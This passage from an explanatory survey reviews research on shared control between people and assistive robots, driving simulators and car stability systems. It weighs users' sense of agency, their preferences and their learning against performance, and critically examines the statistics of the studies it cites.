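Before the main test of the dial, each person made five pairs of grasps at undisclosed shares. The second share in each pair was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the first differed from it by 0 to 0.4. After each pair, people said which grasp had involved more help, or that the two were equal. They also rated four statements about their control over the second grasp.

More people were right than wrong at every difference except 0.1, where most thought the shares were equal. The smallest difference people can reliably notice on this arm therefore seems to be between 0.1 and 0.2. Even so, the average participant judged only three of the five pairs correctly.

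Participants reported less control on all four statements as the robot's share rose. Ratings differed significantly between 0.25 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 0.75, but not between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. A share of 0.25 may therefore have little effect on users' sense of agency, but it also helps them less, since paths were longer at 0 and 0.25 than at higher shares.

Across all 120 rated grasps, the correlation between agency and path length was 0.52. A longer path is worse, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm performed less well. Path length accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in the agency ratings. The statistical test treats the grasps as independent, although each person made five of them.

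### Why other designs can have a different trade-off

The researchers changed the robot's share, which affected both path length and agency ratings, so the correlation between the two does not mean that a longer path makes people feel more in control. Suppose everyone takes a 60-centimetre path and rates agency at 4 without help, then takes a 40-centimetre path and rates it at 2 with full help. The correlation would be perfect, but we could not infer from it how people would rate a different robot that also achieved 40 centimetres.

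Some grasps at high shares already avoided the trade-off. The arm took a nearly optimal path, and the person still rated agency above 3, the neutral point on a five-point scale. This may be because these people were steering almost straight towards the object anyway, so the robot had little to change.

A designer could try to make such cases more common by having the robot follow a path closer to the user's own. Air hockey players, for example, found guidance more comfortable when it pushed towards their predicted move than when it pushed towards the best one. Collier and colleagues also cite research by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, who found that people credited themselves with improvements that came from assistance, even when they knew they were being helped. Together with Ueda and colleagues' finding that people's sense of agency rose with automation over most of the range, this suggests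 that the trade-off depends on the task and on how the robot uses its share of control.

### What people chose with the dial

In the second part of the study, people grasped a thin bottle and a golf ball on a tee, which needed more precise alignment. Each person made eight recorded grasps, 192 in all. The dial started at 0.5 every time, and a screen showed its current setting.

The average share was at or close to 0.5 for 53.6 percent of grasps, around 1 for 20.3 percent and 0 for 4.7 percent. In two thirds of grasps, people did not change the share after the movement began. Almost all the others had one change, and only 15.6 percent of all grasps had a change large enough for people to notice.

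This is weak evidence that people like an equal split. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that starting the dial at 0.5 may have influenced the choice, and suspect that using the dial during a grasp took too much mental effort. Starting it at 0.2 for some people and 0.8 for others would show how much the starting point affected the preference.

The choices at the two ends are more informative, since both required people to move the dial. People chose nearly full automation about four times as often as full manual control, although full automation had received some of the lowest agency ratings and the researchers had told them that speed did not matter. Evidently, some people will accept a loss of agency to avoid effort or mistakes.

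### Asking for more or less help

*Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) describes a robot arm whose users could adjust its help between attempts instead of during them. The study included 13 people without injuries and four with spinal cord injuries. As in the blending design, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence about the user's goal. Three settings determined how the share rose: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it reached its maximum, and the maximum itself. Users asked an operator for "more" or "less" help, and the operator changed the settings.

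Suppose the robot starts helping at a confidence of 0.3 and reaches its maximum share, 0.6, at a confidence of 0.7. When confidence is 0.5, halfway between the two, the robot's share is 0.3. A request for more help lowers both confidence settings by 0.1 and raises the maximum share by 0.1, so at the same confidence the share becomes 0.7 × (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2), or about 0.53. If the user immediately asks for less help, the operator makes a change half as large to keep the settings from swinging back and forth.

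People first tried manual control and three preset levels of help. They then customised the help for two tasks, reaching to grasp an object and reaching to scoop from a bowl, over 34 rounds in total. In seven rounds, the chosen setting was slower than the highest preset level by at least one standard error. In 14, it required more *mode switches*, which change which of the arm's movements the joystick controls. Gopinath concludes that people want something more complex than the least time or effort, because they had already tried a level that did better on both.

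The result for time does not establish this. People made only three recorded attempts at each level, so even if the two settings were equally fast, a gap that large would appear by chance in roughly five to eight of 34 rounds. The result for mode switches is better evidence if the same margin applied to it.

The changes people made between the first and second tasks support Gopinath's conclusion more strongly. Those without injuries reduced the help and then performed worse than before. The four people with spinal cord injuries increased it, became faster and needed fewer mode switches. Both changes in the amount of help were statistically significant. Four people cannot represent everyone with a spinal cord injury, but their choices are a reason not to assume that disabled users always want less automation than other people do.

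### Three weeks with a robot arm

Researchers, including Dragan and Srinivasa, have cited a trial at the University of Central Florida as evidence that users prefer manual control. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues describe the trial in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*. Ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm once a week for three weeks to fetch six household objects from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor. Kim's team randomly assigned them to two groups. The manual group directed each movement and rotation of the gripper. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the robot picked it up.

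The automatic group needed less time and far fewer clicks. At the end, everyone completed a questionnaire about the arm's effect on their lives, with scores from −3 to 3:

| | Manual group | Automatic group |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| Adaptability | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| Self-esteem | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Average | 2.19 | 2.00 |

*Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) takes this as a sign that the patients wanted manual control despite the extra effort, but the trial compared two separate groups, so no patient had tried both modes. The difference of 0.19 is small beside the standard deviation of 0.67 in the automatic group, and with ten people it could easily be due to chance. The trial does show that users can be highly satisfied with a slower, more laborious way of operating an arm.

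In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.9), while in the manual group the relationship was weak (−0.3). Kim and colleagues infer that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. Another explanation, given in slides from UCF, where the team worked, is that the automatic mode was slower and less convenient than its users had expected. When the automatic mode worked at its best, the two groups were about equally satisfied, so a more reliable robot might have closed the gap.

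Learning may also have contributed. *Clinical Activities*, from UCF's Assistive Robotics Lab, reports that the manual group became significantly faster over the three weeks, but the automatic group did not. For objects on the higher shelf, the two groups' times no longer differed significantly. Someone who has relied on a caregiver for years to fetch things may value getting better at doing it herself. *Cyber Human Interaction* similarly suggests that manual control gives people with disabilities a way to regain autonomy and competence.

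### Preferences across household tasks

A person may want different amounts of control over a robot that waters plants and one that handles medicine. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine four household robots and rate how much agency they would feel with each. One robot was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was operated remotely by a professional, and one was operated remotely by the user. From the ratings, the researchers estimated how much agency people lose when a robot acts by itself and when a third party, such as its manufacturer or a hired operator, programs or controls it.

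| Robot | Acts by itself | Third party involved | Predicted agency, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled by the user | No | No | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user | Yes | No | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |
| Operated by a professional | No | Yes | 1.4 |

Having a third party operate the robot reduced users' agency more than automation did. The predicted rating for the professionally operated robot rises to 2.6 if the user trusts the operator. Yang and colleagues recommend letting users program their robots, so that they have both automation and agency. This is a sensible way to give people control without making them steer the robot, though a rating of 2.5 is still below the middle of the scale.

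The participants also ranked the robots for eight tasks. The researchers left two tasks out of the analysis, partly because those tasks had confused people. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly preferred the autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For feeding a dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, direct control was the most common first choice, partly because people wanted a human to be involved. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching prescribed medicine, participants overwhelmingly chose direct control first, and the autonomous robot came last.

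The participants were giving opinions about robots they had only imagined. They were all between 18 and 34, and most had little experience with robots. None of them had to steer a gripper towards a snack for 15 minutes, though some ranked the robot under their own control lower because they doubted they could operate it well.

### When more automation may serve the user better

Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, had ten power wheelchair users try both kinds of control. They used a robot arm to pour popcorn kernels into a jug and put on the lid. In the first round, they steered the arm near an object and then pressed a button on a screen to have the robot do the fine work. In the second, they did everything by joystick. In the third, they could at any point ask a researcher, who stood in for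 the robot's software, to take over.

| | Automatic fine movements | Joystick only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 328 s | 940 s |
| Average mode switches | 17 | 165 |
| Lid placed at the first attempt | 90% | 30% |

Joystick control was also significantly more mentally demanding. Yet seven of the ten participants preferred it, and the other three preferred being able to ask for help. Participants associated the joystick with independence and accomplishment, and one disliked the idea of having to say "robot takeover". *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, a feeding study by Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, likewise found that people with mobility impairments tended to prefer methods that took more effort but gave them more control.

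There are good reasons to honour these preferences. Some users value doing a task themselves, so a robot that finishes sooner can still give them less of what they want. A user also knows things the robot does not, such as whether she is in a hurry or would enjoy the practice. And people may stop using a device that makes them feel powerless, as Collier and colleagues warn, and would then no longer benefit from its better performance.

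But a preference after one session is a poor guide to daily life. People may enjoy the challenge of spending a quarter of an hour making popcorn by joystick once, but find it a burden every evening. Styler and colleagues cite an expert user who could take 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to the mouth, and arm owners who preferred automation for repetitive tasks. Their own participants, who attended a sports event for disabled veterans, had much better arm function than typical owners of these robots. They also always used the automatic mode first, so they had more practice by the time they used the joystick alone.

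The same participants described when they would want more help. Of the seven who asked for it in the third round, three could not see well enough to judge the gripper's position. Others were tired, had failed several times, had tangled the arm or wanted to avoid spilling kernels. One who preferred the joystick said he would use the automatic mode if he were ill or moving badly. Another fell asleep during the joystick round and could not finish it. Like fatigue, pain could make a user want more help, since every additional command may hurt.

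Risk can be a reason for users to keep control or to give it to the robot. Yang and colleagues' participants wanted control over the allergic child's snack because they feared the robot would make the wrong decision. One of the wheelchair users wanted the robot to handle hot drinks because steering the arm by hand could be dangerous. A designer therefore has to ask whose mistake is more likely and what harm it would do. Automation may be safer for carrying a cup even when the user should decide what goes into it.

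A user can exercise control by choosing automation. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers' definitions of autonomy and agency are intertwined, but the two can differ here. A tired user who tells the robot to fetch her dinner may feel little agency over its movements, but she is still deciding how to spend her energy. Overruling her to preserve her sense of agency would be as paternalistic as forcing automation on her.

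Knowing what to do is harder when a user needs help but does not ask for it. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that estimates fatigue, frustration, stress and sadness from the operator's face, heart signals and arm movements. If the combined probability of these states stays above a threshold for a second, the robot takes over one of two arms and moves it to the next object. Thirty people did assembly tasks in three groups of ten. One group had this help, another had help that responded only to the state of the task, and the third had none. Their average ratings of overall control, on a scale from 0 to 10, were 7.40, 6.50 and 5.80 respectively.

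Automatic help therefore does not necessarily make people feel less in control, although Liang and colleagues give only descriptive statistics for these ratings. The results do not show that the benefit came from responding to emotions. The system identified the operator's state correctly only 26 percent of the time, and people reported slightly fewer negative states when the help ignored their emotions (9 percent of annotations, compared with 11 percent).

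With a detector this unreliable, it would be safer for the robot to offer help and let the user accept it with one press. A user who has fallen asleep cannot accept an offer, but she needs the robot to stop rather than finish the popcorn. The arm in the dial study would stop as soon as her hand left the joystick.

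## Racing and parking practice, and what drivers can do once the help is removed

A learner driver will eventually drive alone, so an assistant that helps her practise should also improve her unassisted driving. Srivastava and colleagues built an assistant for learners in racing and parking simulators. It steers towards situations where practice should be most useful and gives back some control there. People who practised with it gained more unassisted skill than people who practised with ordinary blending, and they had about half as many collisions as people who practised alone. However, solo practice improved lap times more. The researchers present these as the first human results of their kind, but earlier assistants had also improved people's unassisted performance.

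### How help can prevent learning

Suppose a bend needs 30 degrees of steering and a beginner in a simulator turns the wheel only 10. With a robot share of 0.8, the car steers 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 degrees and gets round the bend. She may conclude that 10 degrees was enough and then run wide when the help stops. She also learns little by experimenting, because turning the wheel another 10 degrees changes the car's steering by only 2. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that drivers who practise with blending are held back because they wrongly credit their own steering for the result.

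A learner may also let the assistant do the work. Rehabilitation researchers call this *slacking*, which *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* defines as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small. In an experiment described in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, a robot learned how much force each stroke patient needed to reach accurately, and the patients let it do most of the work of lifting their arm. The researchers then made the robot reduce its force whenever errors were small. Patients put in more effort, and their accuracy fell only slightly.

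Help also has to fade faster than the person's effort does. *Human-robot cooperative movement training* reports a test in which four people walked while a robot both disturbed their steps and helped them resist the disturbance. When steps were accurate, the robot kept 90 percent of its help from one step to the next, while people on average kept 76 percent of their own compensation. After five accurate steps, those rates alone would leave 59 percent of the robot's help and 25 percent of the person's compensation. The robot ended up cancelling 62, 88, 99 and 117 percent of the disturbance for the four walkers. Compensation that continues after the disturbance stops is a sign of learning, and these walkers showed much less of it than people do after facing the full disturbance.

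The *guidance hypothesis* predicts more broadly that feedback and guidance help people learn when they are used to reduce errors, but harm learning when people come to rely on them. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) tested this in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* by comparing physical guidance with information about results, each given at a high or low frequency, and their findings supported the hypothesis. One explanation, given in *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, is that learners who depend on feedback may ignore what they sense themselves, and so never learn to detect their own errors.

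More guidance is sometimes better. In *Effect of Physical Guidance on Learning a Tracking Task in Children*, an experimenter guided the hands of children with cerebral palsy on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of practice trials. More guidance made practice more accurate, but the group guided on 75 percent of trials did best when tested. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* found that a joystick that guided children's hands helped them learn to steer a real wheelchair. Guidance may help because it teaches timing, such as when to begin a turn, which is hard to learn from a score given afterwards.

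Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, reports a similar benefit for reverse parking. Eighteen people who drove less than once a month practised in a simulator, in three groups of six. For two groups, a motor turned the steering wheel towards the angle needed to follow an ideal path, pushing harder the farther the car was from the path. The third group had no help. Both guided groups kept closer to the path after the help ended than before it began, while the unguided group did not improve significantly.

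Part of that comparison is unfair, because drivers chose where to start reversing in the first test but started from a fixed point in the second. In a final test they again chose their starting point, and only the group with stronger guidance was still significantly better than at the beginning (p = 0.048). The parked cars also never moved, so the drivers may have learned one particular manoeuvre. Still, drivers are less likely to mistake this kind of help for their own skill, because Wada's drivers had their hands on the wheel as it turned, whereas the beginner in the blended car never feels the extra 16 degrees.

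### An assistant that lets some mistakes through

A learner who never sees the results of her mistakes has little reason to correct them, but some mistakes end in a crash. In *Fake It till You Make It*, Bragg and Brunskill (2019) proposed Stochastic Q-Bumpers, a method in which the assistant intervenes at random, but more often when a mistake would have worse consequences.

The assistant subtracts the value of the learner's action from the value of the best action. If the difference is below a threshold, it executes the learner's action. Above the threshold, it may substitute the best action, with a probability proportional to the difference. Suppose the threshold is 2 points and the probability is a tenth of the difference:

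| Cost of the mistake | Chance of an override |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 0% |
| 4 points | 40% |
| 8 points | 80% |
| 10 points or more | 100% |

If she makes the 4-point mistake ten times, she sees its real result about six times. She sees the result of an 8-point mistake about two times in ten, and never sees the result of a mistake of 10 points or more. By contrast, the copilot that takes the closest acceptable action would block the same mistake in the same situation every time.

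Bragg and Brunskill report that their method greatly improved learning in several tasks, including a complex flight-control task, while giving a high level of support. But each override lets a wrong command lead to a good result, and random overrides make the controls less predictable. Telling the learner when the assistant has replaced her action could reduce both problems.

The method also needs accurate values for every action. Srivastava and colleagues object that it assumes learners update their estimates of those values the way a reinforcement-learning program does, which may not be true of people learning to drive.

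### Proximal State Nudging

Srivastava and colleagues' method needs no model of how people learn. It is based on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development*, the range of tasks a learner can do with help but not alone. The idea is that practice is most useful on these tasks.

The assistant first estimates this gap for each state, which in racing consists of the car's position, angle and speed:

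gap = expected reward from this state with help − expected reward from this state alone

To make these estimates, the researchers collect attempts with and without help and train one model to predict the reward in each case. They then convert the difference into a *learnability* score, φ, between 0 and 1. Suppose a gap of 150 or more counts as 1 and smaller gaps count in proportion. If the robot's normal share of control is 0.8, three places on a track might look like this:

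| Situation | Reward with help | Reward alone | Gap | Learnability φ | Robot share λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight bend | 180 | 60 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Straight | 200 | 195 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Car already spinning off | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.77 |

The driver can already handle the straight, and help hardly improves the result once the car is spinning, so the method treats the bend as the best place to practise.

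Next, the assistant looks a few steps ahead and compares possible paths. It scores each path with a weighted sum of the path's average learnability and its task reward. With equal weights, and rewards also scaled from 0 to 1, a path with a learnability of 0.8 and a reward of 0.5 scores 0.65. A faster path with a learnability of 0.1 and a reward of 0.9 scores 0.5. The assistant chooses the higher-scoring path, takes only its first action, and repeats the comparison from the car's new position.

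Finally, it reduces its own share of control in the states where there is most to learn:

robot share = normal share × (1 − φ)

In the bend, the assistant's share of the steering falls from 0.8 to 0.16. If the driver again steers 10 degrees where 30 are needed, the car now steers 0.16 × 30 + 0.84 × 10 = 13.2 degrees. The car starts to run wide, and she can see that she has steered too little.

The gap measures how much help improves the result, which is not quite the same as how much the driver could learn. If she always scored 0 alone on a very hard bend but an expert controller could bring the score to 180, the gap would be 180, larger than that of the bend in the table. The method would then have her practise on a bend far beyond her ability, with less help. Hard situations have a small gap only if the assistant can't handle them either.

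The formula also keeps the robot's share high on the straight, where the driver hardly needs help. This does little harm in an hour of practice, but someone who used such an assistant every day would rarely practice the skills she already had. A designer could avoid this by also reducing help wherever the driver does well alone.

### Simulated students in Lunar Lander

Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the copilot experiments. The students were reinforcement-learning programs that started as beginners and played 300 games. Every 30 games, the researchers tested them with and without help and updated the learnability estimates. After 90 games, the estimates were low for the area directly below the craft because it was too easy, and for the far right because it was too hard. The assistant therefore guided students towards the areas in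 between, from which they could still recover.

The researchers compared nudging with four alternatives: Bragg and Brunskill's random overrides, the copilot of Reddy and colleagues, blending, and no help. After 300 games, students trained with nudging earned significantly more reward and landed significantly more often by themselves than any other group. With help, the nudged students did about as well as those with the random overrides or the earlier copilot. Students without help crashed many times and learned slowly.

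Students that practiced with nudging did better than those that practiced without help, even when playing unassisted. A beginner who crashes within seconds sees little of the rest of the game, so keeping the craft in the air can give her more to learn from. But the students were programs that learned from rewards, and they could not get bored or slack off. The assistance level was also only 0.1, compared with 0.8 in the tests with people, because higher levels did not improve the students' assisted play and made them worse alone.

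### Racing and parking with human learners

Sixty people, mostly university students, then took part in two driving experiments, 30 in each. In each experiment, ten people practised with nudging, ten with blending at λ = 0.8, and ten alone. The researchers did not test the random overrides or the earlier copilot with people, because both need accurate action values, which are hard to learn for such complex tasks.

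The researchers estimated learnability in advance from other beginners and kept the estimates fixed. For racing, they used 50 demonstrations by novice drivers on a simulated two-mile track. The highest learnability scores were at a tight turn near the end of the lap, and they depended on speed. The assistant would guide a slower driver to take this turn wide and a faster one to concentrate on the stretch after its midpoint. It chose among points on five expert laps, so even the paths it chose for learning were close to an expert's.

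The researchers told drivers to complete each lap as fast as possible. They compared unassisted laps from before and after practice on lap time, closeness to an expert's path and smoothness. Nudging produced larger gains than blending on all three measures. Its gain in lap time was about five times as large, and that difference was statistically significant. Drivers with nudging had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone.

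Solo practice improved lap times significantly more than nudging did, while nudging led to significantly larger gains in smoothness and closeness to the expert's path. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that solo drivers may have concentrated on speed and neglected other aspects of good driving. But the researchers had asked for speed. Someone who wants faster laps in a simulator, where a crash does no harm, might therefore do better to practise alone. In a real car, the collisions would be a strong reason to accept slower progress.

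In the parking experiment, people reversed into a 13-metre gap between two cars. The assistant guided the car to one of eight points for starting the manoeuvre. It chose the most learnable point, estimated from 272 attempts by 17 other beginners. The researchers gave every point the same task reward, so the choice depended only on learnability. After four practice attempts, people parked without help twice from a familiar starting angle and twice from an unfamiliar one.

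Nudging improved parking time and collisions more on average than either alternative, but the strong statistical evidence came mainly from the unfamiliar angle, where the gain was more than seven times that from blending. This suggests that people had learned something more general than a fixed series of movements. Those who practised with nudging often described new strategies, such as where to turn the wheel, while those who practised alone mainly mentioned learning how sensitive the wheel was. The ratio does not measure how well people could park. If blending saved someone half a second, for example, a gain seven times as large would be only 3.5 seconds.

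People practising with nudging had less than 60 percent as many parking collisions as those practising alone, and people practising with blending had even fewer. A designer who cares only about preventing damage during practice would therefore choose blending here, although people learn more with nudging.

The experiments compared complete methods, so they do not show whether the gains came from practising in better places or from having more control there. Testing a group with reduced help at randomly chosen places would distinguish these explanations. The paper's title also refers to reducing "skill atrophy", the loss of an existing skill through reliance on help, but the participants were beginners in a session of about an hour. The results therefore do not show whether the gains last or whether nudging would protect an experienced driver's skill over months of use.

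### Two earlier ways to train people with shared control

Srivastava and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their findings are "the first human-subject results for learning-compatible shared autonomy". Wada's parking study casts doubt on this claim, as do two other papers from 2019 in which people practised with shared control and then worked alone.

In *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction*, Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues (2019) had people swing a virtual pendulum upright and balance it. The pendulum hung from a cart that people controlled by moving one arm, which was strapped to a robot. About 60 times a second, the robot either allowed the person's push or cancelled it with an equal and opposite force, which left the cart moving at its current speed. The robot never made the correct movement for them, so they could still fail.

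The researchers tried two rules for accepting a push. The lenient rule accepted any push that good control could still correct afterwards. The strict rule accepted only pushes in roughly the same direction as an optimal controller's. People succeeded in 79 percent of attempts with the strict rule and 35 percent without it, even though all the robot did was block pushes.

Twenty-eight people took part in the study of the lenient rule. Each made three sets of 30 attempts on one day, and 18 of them had the robot's help in the second set. The groups started at a similar level, but by the last set, when nobody had help, the group that had trained with the robot had improved more on three of four measures. They reached the upright position sooner, made smaller errors and spent more of their time near the goal. The groups' improvement in balancing time did not differ significantly.

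Fitzsimons and colleagues, who studied the strict rule, tested people a week later. The 20 who had trained with the robot did not succeed more often than the 13 who had practised alone. Their average error was slightly smaller (0.621 compared with 0.629), and their movements stayed significantly closer to the goal. These comparisons treated all 990 attempts as independent, although each person made 30. When the researchers accounted for this, they found no significant overall difference between the groups on any measure. The robot-trained group stayed closer to the goal at the start of the second session, but the other group caught up by the end.

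This is modest evidence of lasting benefit, but it is evidence against the idea that help must harm learning. The trained group had never attempted the task without the robot before that second session, but did at least as well as people who had already practised alone.

*Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) describes an assistant that had no information about the task. Twenty people flew a simulated lander across a boundary by any route they liked, through open space, past moving obstacles or between two fixed ones. The assistant could only keep the craft stable and away from obstacles, and would have hovered if left to fly alone.

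Everyone flew ten times in each setting with help and ten times without. Half of them started with the assistant and half without it. Across all flights, people succeeded 96 percent of the time with help and 38.5 percent without. The effect on learning appears in the unassisted flights:

| Setting | Success alone, before any help | Success alone, after flying with help | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
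| Open space | 67% | 77% | Not significant |
| Moving obstacles | 35% | 44% | Not significant |
| Narrow passage | 0% | 18% | p < 0.005 |
| All | 34% | 46% | p = 0.06 |

This comparison has a serious weakness, because the last group had already flown with the assistant while the others had not flown before, so practice alone could explain the improvement. The result for the narrow passage is still useful, because nobody in the first group got through even once. A beginner who always crashes at the entrance can't practise the rest, and the assistant made that practice possible.

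The assistant took over completely when the craft was too close to an obstacle. At other times, it still blocked any command that opposed its own stabilising action, so some of what people learned may have come from having unstable commands blocked, as in the pendulum study.

In both designs, the learner had to produce the movements that achieved the task, because neither the pendulum would swing up nor the lander would cross the boundary by itself. When the assistant blocked a bad command, usually nothing useful happened, so the learner had less reason to think the command had worked. She also had less opportunity to slack off, because she had to keep working. Byeon, Choi and colleagues compare this kind of training to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, where an adult lets the child take control as long as the bicycle is in a safe range.

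Wada's guidance is a partial exception because it pulled the driver along the whole path. But Wada recommends making such guidance too weak to park the car by itself, which would also keep the driver involved.

Srivastava and colleagues' claim to be first is therefore too broad as worded in their conclusion. Their abstract makes a narrower claim, about a *planner* that includes learning, and none of these 2019 studies contradicts it. The assistants in those studies judged commands or followed a path, and did not choose where to take the learner for the sake of practice.

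### Practising one control at a time

*Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), an earlier racing study by some of the same researchers, also found that shared control could improve later solo driving. Srivastava and colleagues gave learners full control of the steering, the brakes or the throttle, while the assistant handled most of the other two. If a learner with full control of the throttle brakes too late for a bend, the assistant can still correct much of the braking. But if she presses the throttle too hard, the car accelerates too much and she can tell that she caused it.

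The assistant chose which control each driver should practise by comparing their laps with and without help and finding the skill that help had improved most. Proximal State Nudging makes the same comparison for places instead of skills. The researchers tested the method by having a professional racing coach watch 20 drivers' laps and rank what each should practise first. For drivers who had received strong help, the method agreed with the coach more than 90 percent of the time. Agreement was significantly lower when the calculation ignored how they drove with help.

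The check supports using the gap to choose what to teach, though it covered only three skills and one coach's opinion. It also shows why a driver's worst skill may be the wrong one to teach first. The coach thought most of these beginners should learn throttle control before braking, and put braking first for only two of them.

Another 30 drivers then practised for five minutes, either alone or with full control of the chosen skill. All of them had already driven two laps with strong help on every control. The researchers compared their first two unassisted laps with three at the end:

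| Average change | Practised alone | Practised the chosen control |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | −11 s | −29 s |
| Jerkiness (lower is smoother) | +2.1 | −6.6 |
| Times the car crossed lane lines or left the track | −3.4 | −33.5 |

All three differences between the groups were statistically significant. Unlike nudging, this method beat solo practice on lap time as well as smoothness. The two studies are not directly comparable, since practice lasted five minutes in one and two laps in the other. But the result suggests that shared control need not make a learner slower if it is clear which part of the driving is hers.

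The researchers also told these drivers which skill to practise, so the advice may have helped as much as the shared control did. No drivers practised a randomly chosen control for comparison, which would have tested whether the choice of control mattered. A coding assistant could divide work similarly, for example by leaving one function for the learner to write, but the driving results do not show whether this would help people learn to program.

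Drivers rated the practice mode significantly more challenging than strong help with every control, but no more or less helpful. One driver who practised steering had a lot of difficulty and did not feel any better at it during practice, but added, "afterwards in the evaluation trials I swear I had improved my steering". In the robot teaching experiment by Tian and colleagues, people's commands improved without their noticing. Learners who set their own level of help might therefore increase it just when the difficulty was helping them improve.

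## Airliners and cars that alter the operator's commands

Cars and airliners have altered their operators' commands in daily use for decades. Electronic stability control, which helps a car follow the path its driver steers, roughly halved the risk of one kind of rollover crash in the latest US government estimate. Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether a pilot should be able to exceed the limits set by flight software, and accident reports do not settle the question. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, software acted on a false sensor reading and the pilots could not easily stop it.

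### Following the path the driver steers

When a driver enters a bend too fast on a wet road, the rear wheels may slide outwards and make the car spin, or the front wheels may slide and make it carry straight on. Electronic stability control (ESC) counters both by braking individual wheels. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains the method in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the rule that made ESC compulsory on new cars and light trucks.

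The computer first works out the driver's intended path from the angle of the steering wheel and the car's speed. Suppose these correspond to a left-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres, and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. To follow the bend, it has to turn at this rate:

speed / radius = 20 / 100 = 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second

A sensor measures how fast the car is actually turning. If the two rates agree, ESC does nothing. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, its rear is sliding out, so the computer brakes the right front wheel, which swings the nose back to the right. If it is turning at only 5 degrees per second, its front is sliding, so the computer brakes the left rear wheel and swings the nose into the bend. In both cases, the computer also cuts engine power and may apply other brakes. It then measures again and adjusts.

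With electronic stability control (ESC), the front wheels still turn as the driver steers them, but the system overrides her other controls. It brakes a wheel when she hasn't touched the brake pedal and reduces power when she may be asking for more.

Electronic stability control (ESC) resembles the copilot that corrected for false beliefs about the controls. According to NHTSA, most drivers only know how a car responds when its tyres have plenty of grip. Above about half a g of sideways acceleration on dry road, the car responds differently, and familiar movements can be wrong. To stop a spin without ESC, a driver has to steer briefly away from where she wants to go, which an average driver in a panic is unlikely to do. With ESC, she can steer where she wants to go, and the car responds much as she expects.

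ESC needs no information about the driver's destination, but it only helps the car follow the path she steers. It can't create grip, so a car going much too fast will still drift off the road, though without spinning. It also does nothing if the driver falls asleep and the car wanders off the road.

NHTSA's test checks that a car both stays stable and responds to the steering wheel. A machine steers the car sharply one way and then the other, starting at 50 miles per hour. One second after the steering wheel returns to the centre, the car may be turning at no more than 35 percent of its peak rate, and after 1.75 seconds at no more than 20 percent. A car that hardly responded to steering could meet these limits, so the car must also move sideways by a minimum distance during the manoeuvre.

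### The effect on rollovers

When NHTSA issued the rule, it estimated from crash data that ESC would prevent 34 percent of single-vehicle crashes involving cars and 59 percent of those involving sport utility vehicles. For rollovers in such crashes, the estimates were 71 percent for cars and 84 percent for sport utility vehicles. The agency expected ESC to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle in the country had it.

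A later NHTSA study, Webb's *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025), instead compared the same models before and after their makers began fitting ESC to every vehicle. The agency had looked for models that gained no other safety features at the same time, and 122 were usable. Webb left out models with optional ESC because the data did not show which vehicles had it. This also removed a possible bias, since buyers who pay extra for a safety feature may drive more carefully.

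The study used a national sample of police-recorded crashes from 2013 to 2015. Webb counted single-vehicle crashes that began with a rollover, or in which the vehicle first hit something that tripped it, such as a kerb. These made up about 1.2 percent of crashes for vehicles without ESC and 0.5 percent for vehicles with it. After Webb adjusted for speed and vehicle type, the risk was 47.7 percent lower with ESC. The 95 percent confidence interval is 16 to 67 percent, so the study is strong evidence that ESC helps but gives only a rough estimate of how much.

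Webb's study was observational, and the vehicles without ESC were from earlier model years. Webb also had to exclude about half of the vehicles because their speed was unknown. The study measured rollovers as a share of recorded crashes, not per mile driven. If ESC also prevents other kinds of crash, as NHTSA's earlier estimates suggest, this method understates its benefit because those crashes never enter the data. Even so, detecting an effect on such a rare event requires data on this scale, which a simulator study with 30 drivers could not provide.

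Webb did not measure drivers' sense of agency or their unassisted skill, but noted that drivers are often unaware that ESC has acted. A driver may not learn that she nearly lost control, so she may take the next bend just as fast. But ordinary driving gives almost no practice in stopping a spin, so drivers probably have little of that skill to lose by relying on ESC.

### Rules on overriding the car

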